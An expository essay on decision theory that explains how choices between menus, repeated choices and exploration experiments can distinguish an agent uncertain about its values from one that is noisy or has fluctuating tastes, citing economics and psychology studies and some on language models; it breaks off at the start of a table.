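Suppose someone has to book a table this morning for dinner tonight. One restaurant serves only steak, another only salad, and a third serves both. A person who knows they will want steak has no reason to prefer the third restaurant to the first, because they would order steak at either. For anyone who knows their later preferences, a menu is exactly as good as the best thing on it, so combining two menus never produces one that is better than both. But a person who isn't sure what they will want may strictly prefer the third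 restaurant to each of the others.

Kreps (1979) showed in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* that one can also reason in the other direction, from choices between menus to uncertainty. An agent chooses between menus as if it were uncertain about its own future tastes when its preferences meet two main conditions. The first is that a menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. The second is that an option that adds nothing to a menu must still add nothing after the menu grows.

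### Booking in the morning or deciding at night

Suppose the three agents in the restaurant example can either make a binding reservation in the morning or wait and decide in the evening. A reservation is worth 1.00 to each of them, since that is A's average value.

If the unsure agent waits, it can read the review and stay at home when its estimate is below 0. This happens on 24% of evenings, and on those evenings its estimate averages −0.83. Staying at home therefore saves it 0.24 × 0.83 = 0.20 per evening on average, which makes the later choice worth 1.20. The general formula for an estimate with mean m and standard deviation s is

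value of choosing later = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s),

where φ is the height of the normal curve. Here that is 1 × 0.76 + 1.41 × 0.31 = 1.20. The fluctuating agent gets the same 1.20, because it can stay at home on evenings when it would not enjoy going out.

The noisy agent gains nothing by waiting. It goes out 76% of the time and gets 1, and otherwise stays at home by mistake and gets 0, so the later choice is worth only 0.76.

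| Agent | Bound to A | Choosing later | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 1.00 | 1.20 | Up to 0.20 to keep the choice open |
| Fluctuating | 1.00 | 1.20 | Up to 0.20 to keep the choice open |
| Noisy, aware of its errors | 1.00 | 0.76 | Up to 0.24 to be bound |
| Noisy, unaware of its errors | 1.00 | 1.00 (as it expects) | Nothing |

The test therefore separates the noisy agent from the other two, but it doesn't separate those two from each other. That takes a series of choices in which the unsure agent can be seen to learn. (The off-switch game uses similar arithmetic for an agent that leaves the later choice to a human.)

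A single answer is not enough even to identify the noisy agent, because it presumably makes errors in the morning too. If those errors also have a standard deviation of 1.41, a noisy agent makes the reservation 57% of the time when it is aware of its errors and 50% of the time when it is not, whereas the unsure agent always waits.

How much an agent values waiting to choose depends on how much it expects to learn. For the unsure agent, choosing later is worth 1.40 with perfect reviews, 1.06 with a review error of 4, and 1.00 with worthless reviews, the same as choosing now. An agent with serious doubts but no prospect of resolving them is therefore indifferent about waiting, just like a noisy agent that is unaware of its errors.

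Payments also help with the scale problem, provided that we know how much the agent values the units it pays in. If everything mattered ten times as much to the unsure agent, it would go out just as often but would pay up to 2.00 to keep the choice open.

Many agents are probably both unsure and noisy. Their reviews raise the value of choosing later, while their errors lower it. An agent with the unsure agent's reviews and the noisy agent's errors would value the later choice at 1.04. If its errors had a standard deviation of about 1.7, they would cancel out the benefit of the review, and the agent would give up nothing to keep the later choice or to avoid it.

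### The same logit choices with different attitudes to menus

The logit formula describes how often an agent picks each option, but not whether it would want those options on its menu. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, study a family of agents that make the same logit choices from any final menu and differ in how they value the menu beforehand. Leaving out discounting, a menu of n options with utilities v₁ to vₙ is worth

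log(e^v₁ + … + e^vₙ) − κ log n,

where the utilities are in units that make the logit precision 1. The parameter κ measures choice aversion, and the last term penalises large menus.

When κ is 0, the random shocks are real utility that the agent will enjoy. Each extra option gives it another chance of a good draw and has no downside, so it always wants a larger menu. Economists usually make this assumption when they model decisions over time, such as when to replace a durable good. When κ is 1, one interpretation is that choosing well takes effort. The agent can pick at random without effort, but making better options more likely takes more effort the further its choices move from an even split.

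In the restaurant example, A has a utility of 1.15 in these units and B has 0. Both agents go out 76% of the time. In the original units, choosing later is worth 1.24 to the agent with κ = 0, and a reservation is worth 1.00. To the agent with κ = 1, choosing later is worth only 0.64, because it gains 0.76 from going out and loses 0.12 to the effort of choosing.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki calculate where the preference switches for a reader who can buy a magazine issue by issue or by subscription. If the reader skips any given issue with probability π, and the subscription has no price advantage, the reader leans towards subscribing when κ is above −log(1 − π)/log 2. For a skipping probability of 24%, the threshold is 0.40. An analyst who fits the standard model sets κ to 0, and so assumes, before looking at any choice between menus, that the agent likes larger ones.

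Even if we knew κ, we couldn't fully tell why an agent's choices vary. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that their model has several equivalent forms. An agent with κ = 0 could have real utility shocks, or it could get a benefit from randomising. An agent with κ = 1 could be giving up utility to avoid errors, or it could have real utility shocks and also lose utility from considering a larger menu.

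The timing of choices gives another clue. In this model, an agent with κ = 0 prefers to decide as early as possible, even if the outcome arrives later, because the shocks come with choosing and it is impatient to have them. An agent with κ of 1 or more dislikes choosing and puts it off. Kreps's diner wants many options and wants to decide late, after finding out what they feel like eating. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how common each of the four combinations of preferences is (larger or smaller menus, with earlier or later choices).

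Duplicate options also help tell the two agents apart. The agent with κ = 0 values two separate tables at the same restaurant 0.60 more than one table, because the model gives each table its own shock. The unsure agent gains nothing from the second table if it realises the same review applies to both.

### Probabilities and stakes in the value of a menu

Kreps's theorem does not separate credence from stakes for Alice and Beth, or even determine which future tastes an agent has in mind.

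An example from Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* shows why. Put in terms of food, a diner chooses among menus of steak, salad and fish and always prefers the longer menu. The diner may expect to crave one of the three dishes and be indifferent between the other two, or may expect to have one of three strict rankings, such as salad first, then steak, then fish. Both accounts fit all the diner's choices between menus.

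Putting lotteries on the menu solves this problem. Suppose the menu contains steak and a coin toss between salad and fish, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between steak and salad. On the first account, the new coin toss is never better than what is already there. On the second, a diner who ranks salad first and steak second would prefer it to both existing options, so the longer menu is strictly better. Dekel and colleagues prove that when menus include lotteries, the agent's choices between menus determine the set of possible later tastes, as long as each taste obeys expected utility.

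They also show when the value of a menu M takes the form

V(M) = Σ μ(s) × max U_s(x),

where the maximum is over the options x in M. Each s is a possible later taste, μ(s) is the weight on that taste, and U_s(x) is how much the agent would value x if it had that taste. It is natural to read μ(s) as a probability. The agent then expects to discover its taste, pick the best option by that taste, and get the resulting utility.

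But this formula has the same problem as expected choiceworthiness, because only the product of μ(s) and U_s matters. If we divide a taste's probability by 8 and multiply all its utilities by 8, its contribution to every menu stays the same. (The probabilities then no longer add up to 1, but scaling them all up by the same factor doesn't affect which menu is better.)

Standard decision theory avoids this problem by assuming that prizes are worth the same in every state of the world. If £10 is worth as much to someone on a rainy day as on a dry one, the bets they accept reveal how likely they think rain is. That assumption doesn't hold here, because an agent wants flexibility precisely when it expects how much the options are worth to vary.

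One could still look for something whose value does not vary, as some economists do when they assume that money is worth the same to the agent under every taste. That assumption fails for Alice, because a fee also matters 8 times as much to her if the demanding theory is true. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) instead allows choices between menus to depend on outside information, so that the agent's beliefs about external events can be used to measure its beliefs about its tastes.

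### Adding the choices made from the menu

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, solve the problem by adding a second kind of data. They suppose an observer knows both how the agent ranks menus in the first period and how often it picks each option from each menu in the second. Two axioms connect the menu rankings to the choice frequencies.

The first says that if adding an option x to a menu M makes the menu strictly better, the agent must sometimes pick x from the enlarged menu. In symbols,

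if M ∪ {x} ≻ M, then P(x | M ∪ {x}) > 0,

where M ∪ {x} is the menu with x added, ≻ means "is strictly preferred to", and P is the frequency of choice. An agent that obeys this axiom never pays for flexibility it won't use.

The second axiom is roughly the converse, that an agent that sometimes picks x should value having it on the menu. This needs a qualification, since someone who is indifferent between two identical dishes may toss a coin between them and lose nothing if one disappears. Ahn and Sarver rule out such ties by changing the options slightly. If x is really the best option under some taste, a slightly worse version of x will still be the best, whereas a tie would break. The axiom therefore says:

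if there is some ε > 0 such that P(y | N ∪ {y}) > 0 for every option y within ε of x and every menu N within ε of M, then M ∪ {x} ≻ M.

Their main theorem assumes that the agent ranks menus by the formula of Dekel and colleagues and chooses from them according to a random utility model, with a finite number of tastes in each case. Both axioms then hold if and only if a single set of tastes, probabilities and utilities explains both the menu rankings and the choices from menus. The first axiom ensures that every taste the agent anticipated occurs, and the second rules out unanticipated tastes.

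This joint account is also unique. Choice frequencies alone determine the probability of each taste but not its stakes, because multiplying all the utilities under one taste by 8 does not change what the agent picks when it has that taste. Choices between menus determine the product of probability and stakes, so dividing by the probability gives the stakes. The only remaining freedom is to multiply all the utilities by one common factor and to add a constant to the utilities under each taste, neither of which changes how the stakes compare between tastes.

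The uniqueness depends on assuming that the agent expects each taste at the rate it actually occurs. The axioms require only that the agent anticipate the right tastes. If an agent thinks a taste has a 20% chance and it turns up two thirds of the time, both axioms can still hold. The theorem's representation then gives that taste a probability of two thirds and shrinks its stakes to compensate. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that this is a normalisation they chose, and they defend it as resting on observed choices.

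The noisy agent breaks the second axiom. It stays at home 24% of the time, and would do so about as often if the options changed slightly, so the axiom requires it to value having the option to stay at home. If it knows about its errors, it would prefer a menu without that option. That preference also violates the assumption, which Ahn and Sarver make throughout, that a larger menu is never worse.

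If the noisy agent is unaware of its errors, its behaviour has another explanation. Ahn and Sarver show that an agent that obeys the first axiom but not the second can be described as having completely overlooked some of its future tastes. An agent that uses an option it would not have paid for may therefore have chosen by mistake, or it may have failed to foresee a real desire to stay at home.

The first axiom doesn't help detect response noise. An agent with logit errors picks every option some of the time, so it can't violate that axiom, as Fudenberg and Strzalecki point out.

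### Alice and Beth after learning the answer

Suppose Alice and Beth can commit their £20 now or wait until they learn which moral theory is true. If we set the value of buying the nets to 0 on both theories, dinner is worth 3 on the permissive theory and −1 on the demanding one (−8 on Alice's scale).

| | Alice | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the demanding theory | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| Stakes if it is true | 8 times as high | The same |
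| Bound to the nets | 0 | 0 |
| Bound to dinner | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Choosing after learning | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| Expected share of nets after learning | 20% | 67% |

Alice's values are again 2.4 times Beth's in every case, so the two rank all menus the same way. Both would rather wait than commit, and would rather commit to dinner than to the nets. They differ only in what they expect to choose after learning. Alice expects to buy the nets one time in five, and Beth two times in three.

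With both kinds of data, an observer can work out the stakes. The choices between menus show that, for both Alice and Beth, the demanding theory has twice the weight of the permissive one. If Alice then buys the nets in 20% of cases, she learns that the demanding theory is true a quarter as often as the permissive one, so its stakes must be 8 times as high to give it twice the weight. If Beth buys the nets in 67% of cases, the demanding theory is true twice as often as the permissive one, which accounts for all of its extra weight, so the stakes are equal.

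These frequencies have no obvious source. If there is a single correct answer about obligations to distant strangers, Alice can learn it only once. Restarting an AI agent a thousand times and telling it the answer each time wouldn't help, since the answer would always be the same. The observer would need many separate moral questions on which the agent had the same credences and stakes, and the agent's credences would have to be accurate on average.

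A single question still provides some evidence, under the same assumption of accuracy. The agent is 3.3 times as likely to end up buying the nets with Beth's credence as with Alice's, and 2.4 times as likely to end up having dinner with Alice's credence as with Beth's.

### Paying for a flexible work contract

Kreps's explanation of flexibility went largely untested for decades. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Dean and McNeill, 2014) tested it with 239 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The participants added pairs of three-digit numbers. A Low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct answers, a High contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a Flex contract offered both targets and let the worker decide during the session which to aim for.

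Each participant first worked under each of the three contracts for up to 15 minutes. They then chose between pairs of contracts for a fourth session, with various side payments attached to one contract or the other. The computer put one of these choices into effect. Dean and McNeill counted a preference as strict if the person gave up at least a cent for it. They kept only the 124 people who answered the payment questions consistently and never turned down a side payment of $0.50, which was more than any contract could earn.

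Of these 124 people, 35% strictly preferred Flex to both other contracts. Another 32% valued only one of the two targets, 19% were indifferent among the three contracts, and 9% gave inconsistent rankings. Only 6% paid to have fewer options. Dean and McNeill also varied the low target between 5 and 20 answers, and 48% strictly preferred flexibility in at least one version.

Random answers would have put 6% or 17% of people in the flexible group, depending on the simulation method. But the share among all 239 participants was 43%, so about half of those excluded for poor answers appeared to want flexibility. Careless answering may therefore produce more apparent demand for flexibility than the simulations suggest.

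People's behavior under the Flex contract is better evidence. Of those who had paid to add the low target to the High contract, 37% stopped at that target, compared with 9% of those who had not. Of those who had paid to add the high target to the Low contract, 77% reached it, compared with 42% of the others. These results fit Ahn and Sarver's first axiom. On the second axiom, 83% of the people who stopped at the low target had been willing to pay for it, as had 71% of those who reached the high one. Leaving out people who were indifferent between all the contracts raises these figures to 96% and 83%.

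Dean and McNeill observed each person only once under each contract, so they had to pool data across people to estimate choice frequencies. The pooled figures fit the axioms, but they don't show that any one person would choose differently on different occasions, and they couldn't be used to separate an individual's probabilities from the stakes.

A second experiment added uncertainty deliberately. The high target was 30 answers, 70 answers, or a random draw between the two, made after people chose a contract but before they started work. Of the 61 people who passed the checks, 41% wanted flexibility when the target was random, compared with 23% when it was 30 and 16% when it was 70. This shows that uncertainty can cause a demand for flexibility, and that the uncertainty need not be about values, because someone who knows exactly how much they dislike arithmetic would still want to see the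 target before deciding.

In the first experiment, people might have wanted Flex because they feared running out of time. Dean and McNeill think this unlikely. People worked too slowly to reach the high target in only 12% of the sessions that offered it, and these people wanted flexibility less often than the others (17% against 39%). Dean and McNeill prefer the explanation that people did not know how they would weigh effort against money when the time came. That counts against pure response noise, but it fits both people who are unsure how tiring the work will be and people whose energy varies from one session to the next.

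### Temptation and the cost of choosing

An agent may also prefer a smaller menu because it expects to be tempted. A dieter might choose a restaurant that doesn't serve steak for fear of ordering it. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by giving some tastes negative weight in their formula, so an option the agent would enjoy later makes the menu worse now. A combined menu can then be worse than either of the original two. Someone who is sometimes tempted by sweet snacks and sometimes by salty ones might accept a menu with a healthy snack and one tempting snack, but not a menu with the healthy snack and both tempting ones.

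A dieter who sometimes gives in resembles the noisy agent, since both pay to remove an option they would otherwise sometimes pick. Asking for prices as well as choices can help tell them apart. On a night when the dieter is going to order steak, they would also name a higher price for it than for salad, while the noisy agent's prices don't predict its mistakes. A dieter who always resists is easier to identify, because they may pay to remove steak they never order, just to avoid the unpleasantness of resisting it. The noisy agent has no reason to remove an option it never picks.

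Some agents dislike choosing. Fudenberg and Strzalecki remark that they would sometimes prefer one great option to a menu with that option and several awful ones, because choosing takes effort and they might make a mistake. Adding a duplicate option to the menu can distinguish these two reasons. An agent that worries only about mistakes doesn't mind being offered a second table at the same restaurant, because both tables are equally good. An agent that dislikes large menus as such, with κ above 1, would give something up to avoid the extra option.

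A penalty for choosing can also hide real doubt. In the restaurant example, waiting is worth 0.20 to the unsure agent, so if deciding in the evening carried a penalty of 0.25, it would make a reservation in the morning, as the noisy agent does.

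## Watching an agent choose again as it learns

The unsure agent and the fluctuating agent would give up the same amount to keep a choice open, so their choices between menus look the same. An observer can tell them apart by watching a series of choices, because the unsure agent is learning about a value that stays the same, while the fluctuating agent's value keeps changing.

Suppose each agent now faces the same restaurant every evening, and staying at home is still worth 0. Each evening the noisy agent makes a new error and the fluctuating agent has a new taste. Both go out 76% of the time whatever they did the night before, so on every later evening they repeat their previous choice with probability 0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 64%.

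The unsure agent reads a new review of the restaurant each evening and remembers the old ones. Averaged over many restaurants, its behaviour changes as follows:

| Evening | Goes out | Repeats the previous evening's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | – |
| 2 | 73% | 86% |
| 4 | 71% | 93% |
| 11 | 70% | 97% |
| In the long run | 69% | 100% |

The agent eventually learns what each restaurant is worth and stops switching. It ends up going to the 69% of restaurants that are better than staying at home and skipping the rest. Switching lasts longest for restaurants worth close to 0.

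This pattern depends on memory. If the agent forgot the old reviews and read one new review each evening, it would repeat its previous choice 75% of the time, no matter how many evenings passed. The rate is above 64% only because reviews of a good restaurant tend to be good. The agent's choices would exactly match those of a noisy agent that knows each restaurant's value to it, if those values across restaurants and the noisy agent's errors both had a standard deviation of 1. If the forgetful agent read the same review every evening, it would make the same choice every evening and look certain. A language model that starts each conversation afresh also forgets, so a thousand separate conversations cannot show whether its choices would settle.

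### What an earlier choice reveals

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, work out what a random utility model implies for sequences of choices. An observer sees only the choices, but each choice is a clue to the utility behind it, which may in turn be a clue to the next one. In a two-period case, the observed frequencies satisfy

P(y from N, after x from M) = P(U₁ ranks y highest in N, given that U₀ ranked x highest in M),

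where U₀ and U₁ are the utilities in the two periods and M and N are the menus. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to do so in 2020, for example, because political preferences tend to last.

In the restaurant example, the unsure agent goes out on the second evening 89% of the time if it went out on the first, but only 22% if it stayed at home. For the noisy and fluctuating agents, both figures are 76%. Economists call the link between the unsure agent's past and present choices history dependence. History dependence doesn't prove that an agent is learning. A fluctuating agent whose moods last several days would also show it, as would a population of people with different but fixed tastes, which is the kind of data Frick and colleagues mainly have in mind.

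Ignoring history can make consistent choosers look irrational. In one example, parents choose between two schools and then arrange after-school care. Parents at either school can use a private centre or care for their children at home, and the first school also runs a cheap programme. At the first school, 30% of parents choose the private centre, compared with 20% at the second. In a random utility model, adding an option can't make an existing one more popular, but the parents who chose the first school may differ from those who chose the second.

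The theory also limits how past options can affect later choices. Suppose two shops have customers with the same mix of preferences, and 80% of the customers in each shop buy ordinary milk. One shop briefly stocks an extra organic brand, which draws customers only from the other organic brand. The following week, when both shops sell the same two brands, the customers who bought ordinary milk must buy each brand at the same rates in both shops, because their earlier choice revealed the same information about them. If just seeing the extra brand changed what they bought later, the model would be wrong.

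### Evolving tastes and evolving beliefs

In the basic model, utilities can change in any way at all. Frick and colleagues then consider an agent that looks ahead and correctly anticipates how its utility may change. Its utility from consuming z now and choosing from menu M next time is

U_t(z, M) = u_t(z) + δ_t E_t[max U_{t+1}(x)],

where the maximum is over the options x in M, u_t is the agent's current taste, δ_t is the weight it gives to the future, and E_t is its expectation given what it knows at time t. They call this Bayesian evolving utility. It covers both the unsure agent and the fluctuating one.

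The special case that fits the unsure agent is Bayesian evolving beliefs. The agent has a fixed taste ũ that it doesn't know, and acts on its best estimate,

u_t = E_t[ũ].

A rational agent cannot expect its estimate of a fixed quantity to rise or fall. If it expects tomorrow's review to raise its estimate of how good a restaurant is, it should already have raised that estimate. But tastes can change predictably. Someone may want steak tonight and know that they will want salad tomorrow.

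We can therefore tell the agents apart by having each decide this evening, after reading the review or noticing its mood, where to eat both tonight and tomorrow. The unsure agent chooses the restaurant for both nights if its estimate is above 0 and home for both otherwise, because its best estimate for tomorrow is the same as for tonight. On the 24% of evenings when the fluctuating agent doesn't feel like going out, it stays at home tonight but books the restaurant for tomorrow, when its taste will again average 1. It never does the reverse. The noisy agent, if it makes a separate error in judging each plan, sometimes chooses home tonight and the restaurant tomorrow, and sometimes the reverse.

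This test separates all three agents, including the two that tests with dominated options, prices and menus could not tell apart. Frick and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an agent has evolving utility and always ranks some pair of outcomes the same way. Then it behaves as if it were learning about a fixed taste if and only if it never commits to a varying plan when both of the matching constant plans are available.

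Passing the test shows only that the agent behaves as if it were learning. An agent's taste could drift so that its current level is always the best forecast of its future level, and that agent would pass even though it has nothing to learn. To tell such drift from learning, the observer would need to check whether the agent's changes of mind follow the reviews.

Many real records contain no such commitments, only a choice today followed by another tomorrow. For these records, Frick and colleagues show that a condition called consumption inertia distinguishes a learning agent. If the agent chose x from a menu that also contained y, and now chooses between only x and y, it must choose x again with positive probability. This is because an agent that thought x was better cannot have been sure that it would change its mind.

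The restriction to two options is necessary because learning can make an agent stop choosing a compromise. Susan, the doctor who was unsure how much chimpanzees matter, split the drug between her two patients. Once she learns how much they matter, she will never split it again if all three options are available. But if she can only split it or give it all to Anne, and chimpanzees turn out to matter, she will still split it.

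Inertia is a weak test, however, because the fluctuating agent passes it too. After going out one evening, it goes out the next 76% of the time, and the test requires only a positive probability. A learning agent could do the same. Its estimate might be 0.5 tonight, with a 76% chance of rising to 0.74 and a 24% chance of falling to −0.26, which average to 0.5. If its estimate were −0.5, it might have a 76% chance of rising to 0.1 and a 24% chance of falling to −2.4. The observer sees only whether the agent goes out, so the two-evening record can't rule out these estimates.

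A longer record is more informative because estimates of a fixed value must eventually converge. A learning agent could switch often for a while, but it could not keep switching on 36% of evenings forever. How soon it should settle depends on how informative the reviews are, so it helps if the experimenter controls the reviews.

Frick and colleagues distinguish inertia from consumption persistence, in which people who chose an option yesterday are at least as likely to choose it today as people who chose something else. Persistence corresponds to tastes that tend to last, and an agent can have either property without the other. Their model also assumes that past choices do not change tastes. If an agent grew fond of any restaurant it visited often, its choices would settle without its learning anything. Bad reviews would help distinguish this from learning, since they should change a learning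 agent's choices but need not break a habit.

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) extends this framework to agents that are also learning about the outside world. For example, a student may be unsure both which career would suit them and which jobs will be available. The observer can see how the job market turns out, and so can test whether the student's beliefs about it are accurate. The observer has no such record of the student's tastes, but Duraj shows how to compare how quickly two agents learn about their own tastes.

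### When waiting gets a random shock of its own

Economists who estimate models of decisions over time usually add a random shock to the utility of every action. This is convenient because no observed choice is then impossible under the model. But Frick and colleagues show that these shocks can make an agent act as if keeping a choice open were bad.

In their stopping example, someone can consume a now or wait and then choose between a and b, where b might be a new model that isn't on sale yet. If shocks apply only to consumption, waiting is worth

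δE[max(v(a) + ε_a, v(b) + ε_b)],

where v is average utility and the ε terms are next period's shocks. The usual model adds another shock for the act of waiting, even though the person consumes nothing while waiting. That extra shock has nothing to do with what the later choice is worth.

Suppose the person must choose between keeping one option for later and keeping two. With shocks only to consumption, they never give up the second option unless it is worthless to them. In the usual model with independent shocks, they sometimes give it up even when it has value, because the smaller menu happened to get the better shock. If the second option is the better one on average, larger shocks make this mistake more common, even though they also make having two options more valuable.

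The timing of a decision can produce a stronger effect. A student with offers from two PhD programmes can commit before or after the visit days, and will attend the visits and start the programme at the same time either way. If shocks affect only consumption, the student always waits, but in the usual model the student commits early more than half the time. Fudenberg and Strzalecki found this impatience for shocks in the logit case, and Frick and colleagues show that it does not depend on the logit formula.

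The agent in the model looks forward to the shocks, which makes them hard to reinterpret as mistakes, because an agent aware of its mistakes would give something up to avoid them.

The choice of model also affects estimates of patience. Suppose a is worth 1 on average and b is worth 0, all shocks are normal with standard deviation 1, and the agent's true discount factor is 0.5. The later choice is worth 1.20 when it arrives, so waiting is worth 0.60 today. If shocks apply only to consumption, the agent takes a immediately 66% of the time. An analyst who adds a shock to waiting would estimate a discount factor of 0.36 from the same behaviour. If the true factor were 0.9, the estimate would be 0.93. The extra noise pulls predicted choices towards an even split, so the analyst has to exaggerate the agent's patience or impatience to fit the behaviour.

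### Choosing in order to learn

So far, the agent has been able to learn from reviews without eating at the restaurant. If the only way to learn about a restaurant is to eat there, a visit has value beyond the meal. Suppose the unsure agent has read one review, expects no more, and would learn the restaurant's exact worth from a single visit. With one evening left, it should go only if its estimate is above 0. With six left, it should go on the first evening even if its estimate is almost as low as −1, because if the restaurant turns out to be good, it can return on the other five. The fluctuating and noisy agents have no such reason to go.

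In 2014 the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues used this idea in an experiment known as the horizon task. Students played 320 short games, each with two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. One machine paid more on average, but individual payouts varied with a standard deviation of 8 points. The computer dictated the first four plays, split either two and two or one and three between the machines. The student then had either one free choice or six, and knew in advance which it would be.

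Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first free choice. All the plays before it were dictated, so the students' own preferences could not have affected what they knew about the machines. The researchers modelled each machine's value as its average payout so far, plus a bonus if it was the less familiar one and a small bias towards one side of the screen, and then added logistic noise.

With six choices ahead, students picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average payout was 8 points lower. This bonus for unfamiliarity was larger in long games than in short ones for 25 of the 30 students analysed, a pattern researchers call directed exploration. The difference is good evidence of uncertainty because a fixed taste for unfamiliar machines would have affected short games just as much.

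The students' choices also became noisier in long games, in 28 of 30 cases. Wilson and colleagues called this random exploration. Choosing more randomly can help someone find a better machine without calculating what the information is worth, although an ideal player would have had no noise. An agent's error rate can therefore depend on how useful exploration is, which makes it harder to treat noise as a fixed property of the agent.

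Some of this noise may not have been random. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, gave people the same game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them it was a repeat. Someone who picks the better-looking machine 76% of the time should choose differently in the two games 36% of the time if their errors are independent, and never if their errors are a fixed response to the sequence of payouts.

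The actual rate was between the two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability came from consistent responses to the payouts that the standard model had missed. The rest, up to 86%, was random or at least unrelated to what was on the screen. An estimate of noise therefore partly reflects what the analyst's model leaves out. Both parts grew by about the same proportion in long games.

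### Randomness caused by doubt

An expected-value maximiser does not choose randomly just because it is uncertain, but some learning rules do. In 1933 the statistician William Thompson proposed one that is now called Thompson sampling. The agent draws one possible value for each option from its beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. If its beliefs are normal and there are two options, it picks the first with probability

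P(1 over 2) = Φ((Q₁ − Q₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are its estimates and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of its beliefs. This is Thurstone's formula with uncorrelated impressions, except that the spread now measures how unsure the agent is.

Suppose such an agent estimates that a restaurant is worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1.41, and knows that staying home is worth 0. It goes out 76% of the time, like the three original agents. If more reviews leave the estimate at 1 but reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, it goes out 98% of the time. The randomness of this agent's choices therefore indicates how much it still doesn't know, whereas the original unsure agent's randomness indicated how much the reviews had taught it.

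Gershman (2018), in *Uncertainty and exploration*, separated the randomness of Thompson sampling from a bonus for unfamiliar options by varying two kinds of uncertainty independently. The bonus depends on relative uncertainty, which is how much less the agent knows about one option than about the other, while Thompson sampling depends on total uncertainty, which is how little the agent knows about the two together.

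*Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, by Gershman and Tzovaras, reports a later version of the experiment, in which 116 participants each played 30 games of ten choices. Participants saw each machine labeled as safe, if it always paid the same amount, or risky, if its payouts varied. One play is enough to learn what a safe machine pays, while a risky one remains uncertain for longer.

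Plotting how often people chose the first machine against its advantage over the second gives a curve. When only one machine was risky, the curve shifted in that machine's favour, so people chose it more often than its payouts alone would justify, but the slope did not change significantly. When both were risky, the curve was flatter than when both were safe, so people responded less to a given difference in value, but the curve did not shift significantly towards either machine.

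Gershman and Tzovaras combined these effects in one equation,

P(1 over 2) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU),

where V is the difference between the estimated values, RU is relative uncertainty and TU is total uncertainty. The first term alone describes an agent with a constant level of noise. The second adds the bonus, and the third adds randomness that grows with doubt. All three terms improved the fit, and the weights on both uncertainty terms were clearly positive. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, found the same signs in 31 people, with a clear shift in the curve but only weak evidence that it flattened (p = 0.07).

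Both effects have other possible explanations. People who enjoy gambling would also favour the risky machine, but they should do so even on their last turn, when learning can no longer help them. The curve could flatten because people learn less accurately from variable payouts. The equation partly addresses this by using total uncertainty at each choice, but the calculation assumes that people learn like an ideal statistician.

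Thompson sampling isn't a complete account of human behaviour either. In its standard form, it doesn't account for how many choices remain, so it wouldn't produce the extra noise in Wilson's long games. It also behaves differently with more than two options, as *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out. Suppose two restaurants have estimates of 1 with standard deviations of 0.1, and a third has an estimate of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 2. Thompson sampling picks the third 47% of the time and each of the others 27%, so the agent most often chooses the option with the lowest estimate. An observer who assumed constant noise would conclude that the agent valued that option most.

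### Exploration by language models

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) applied this approach to language models. It compared them with people and with standard learning algorithms on two slot-machine tasks, one with fixed average payouts and one with average payouts that changed over time. It fitted choice models to measure directed and random exploration separately.

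In the stable task, models without extended reasoning could lose about as few points as people did relative to always choosing the best machine, but they differed from people in both the amount and the type of exploration. Letting models reason before they answered increased their directed exploration, which reached human levels in the stable task. In the changing task, reasoning brought their losses close to human levels in some settings, but they still explored less effectively than people. These models are at least a year old, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

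The increase in directed exploration is more informative than the scores. A model's choices can vary because of its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, but there is no reason to expect that variation to favour the machine the model has the least information about. If the model favoured that machine more when many choices remained, that would be evidence that it treats information as useful. It can do this only if the earlier payouts are still in its context, the text it can read when it chooses.

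But slot machines test for uncertainty about facts. A model may be unsure which machine gives more points but certain that it wants points. A test for value uncertainty would need outcomes that the model can judge better, by its own standard, after experience or reflection. The experimenter could let the model try an unfamiliar kind of task, keep a record of what it concluded, and then ask it to choose again. If the model is learning what such tasks are worth to it, it should be more willing to try one when it has many choices left, and its choices should become more consistent as the record grows.

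## Asking the same question three times in a row, and offering a coin flip

The tests in the last section give an agent time to learn or change its mood, but an observer can also repeat a question before anything relevant changes. Suppose we ask each of the three agents three times within a minute whether it wants to go to tonight's restaurant. The unsure agent still has the same review and the fluctuating agent is still in the same mood, so both give the same answer every time. If the noisy agent makes a new error each time, it changes its answer at least once in 55% of cases.

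An agent may also vary its answers on purpose. In deliberate randomisation, an agent chooses a mixture of options because it prefers the mixture to each option alone. An expected-value maximiser never does this, however unsure it is, because the value of a mixture is an average of the values of its options and can't exceed the best of them. None of the three agents would therefore pay for a coin flip between the restaurant and home, except by mistake.

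### Repetitions that people know about

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tried both tests on 80 students in Los Angeles. Each question offered two gambles that paid tokens worth 5 cents each, depending on the roll of a four-sided die. Three questions had a dominated option, three were easy, with one gamble clearly better, and the other four were hard. In one of the hard questions, the first gamble paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56.

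In the first part, each of the ten questions came up four times, far apart and without warning. On one of the four occasions, students could also pay 1 token to have the computer flip a coin between the gambles. In a later part, students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and knew in advance that they would. Only one randomly chosen round from the two parts counted for payment, so students couldn't build a portfolio of different gambles.

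| Students who switched at least once | Spaced, unannounced | In a row, announced |
|---|---|---|
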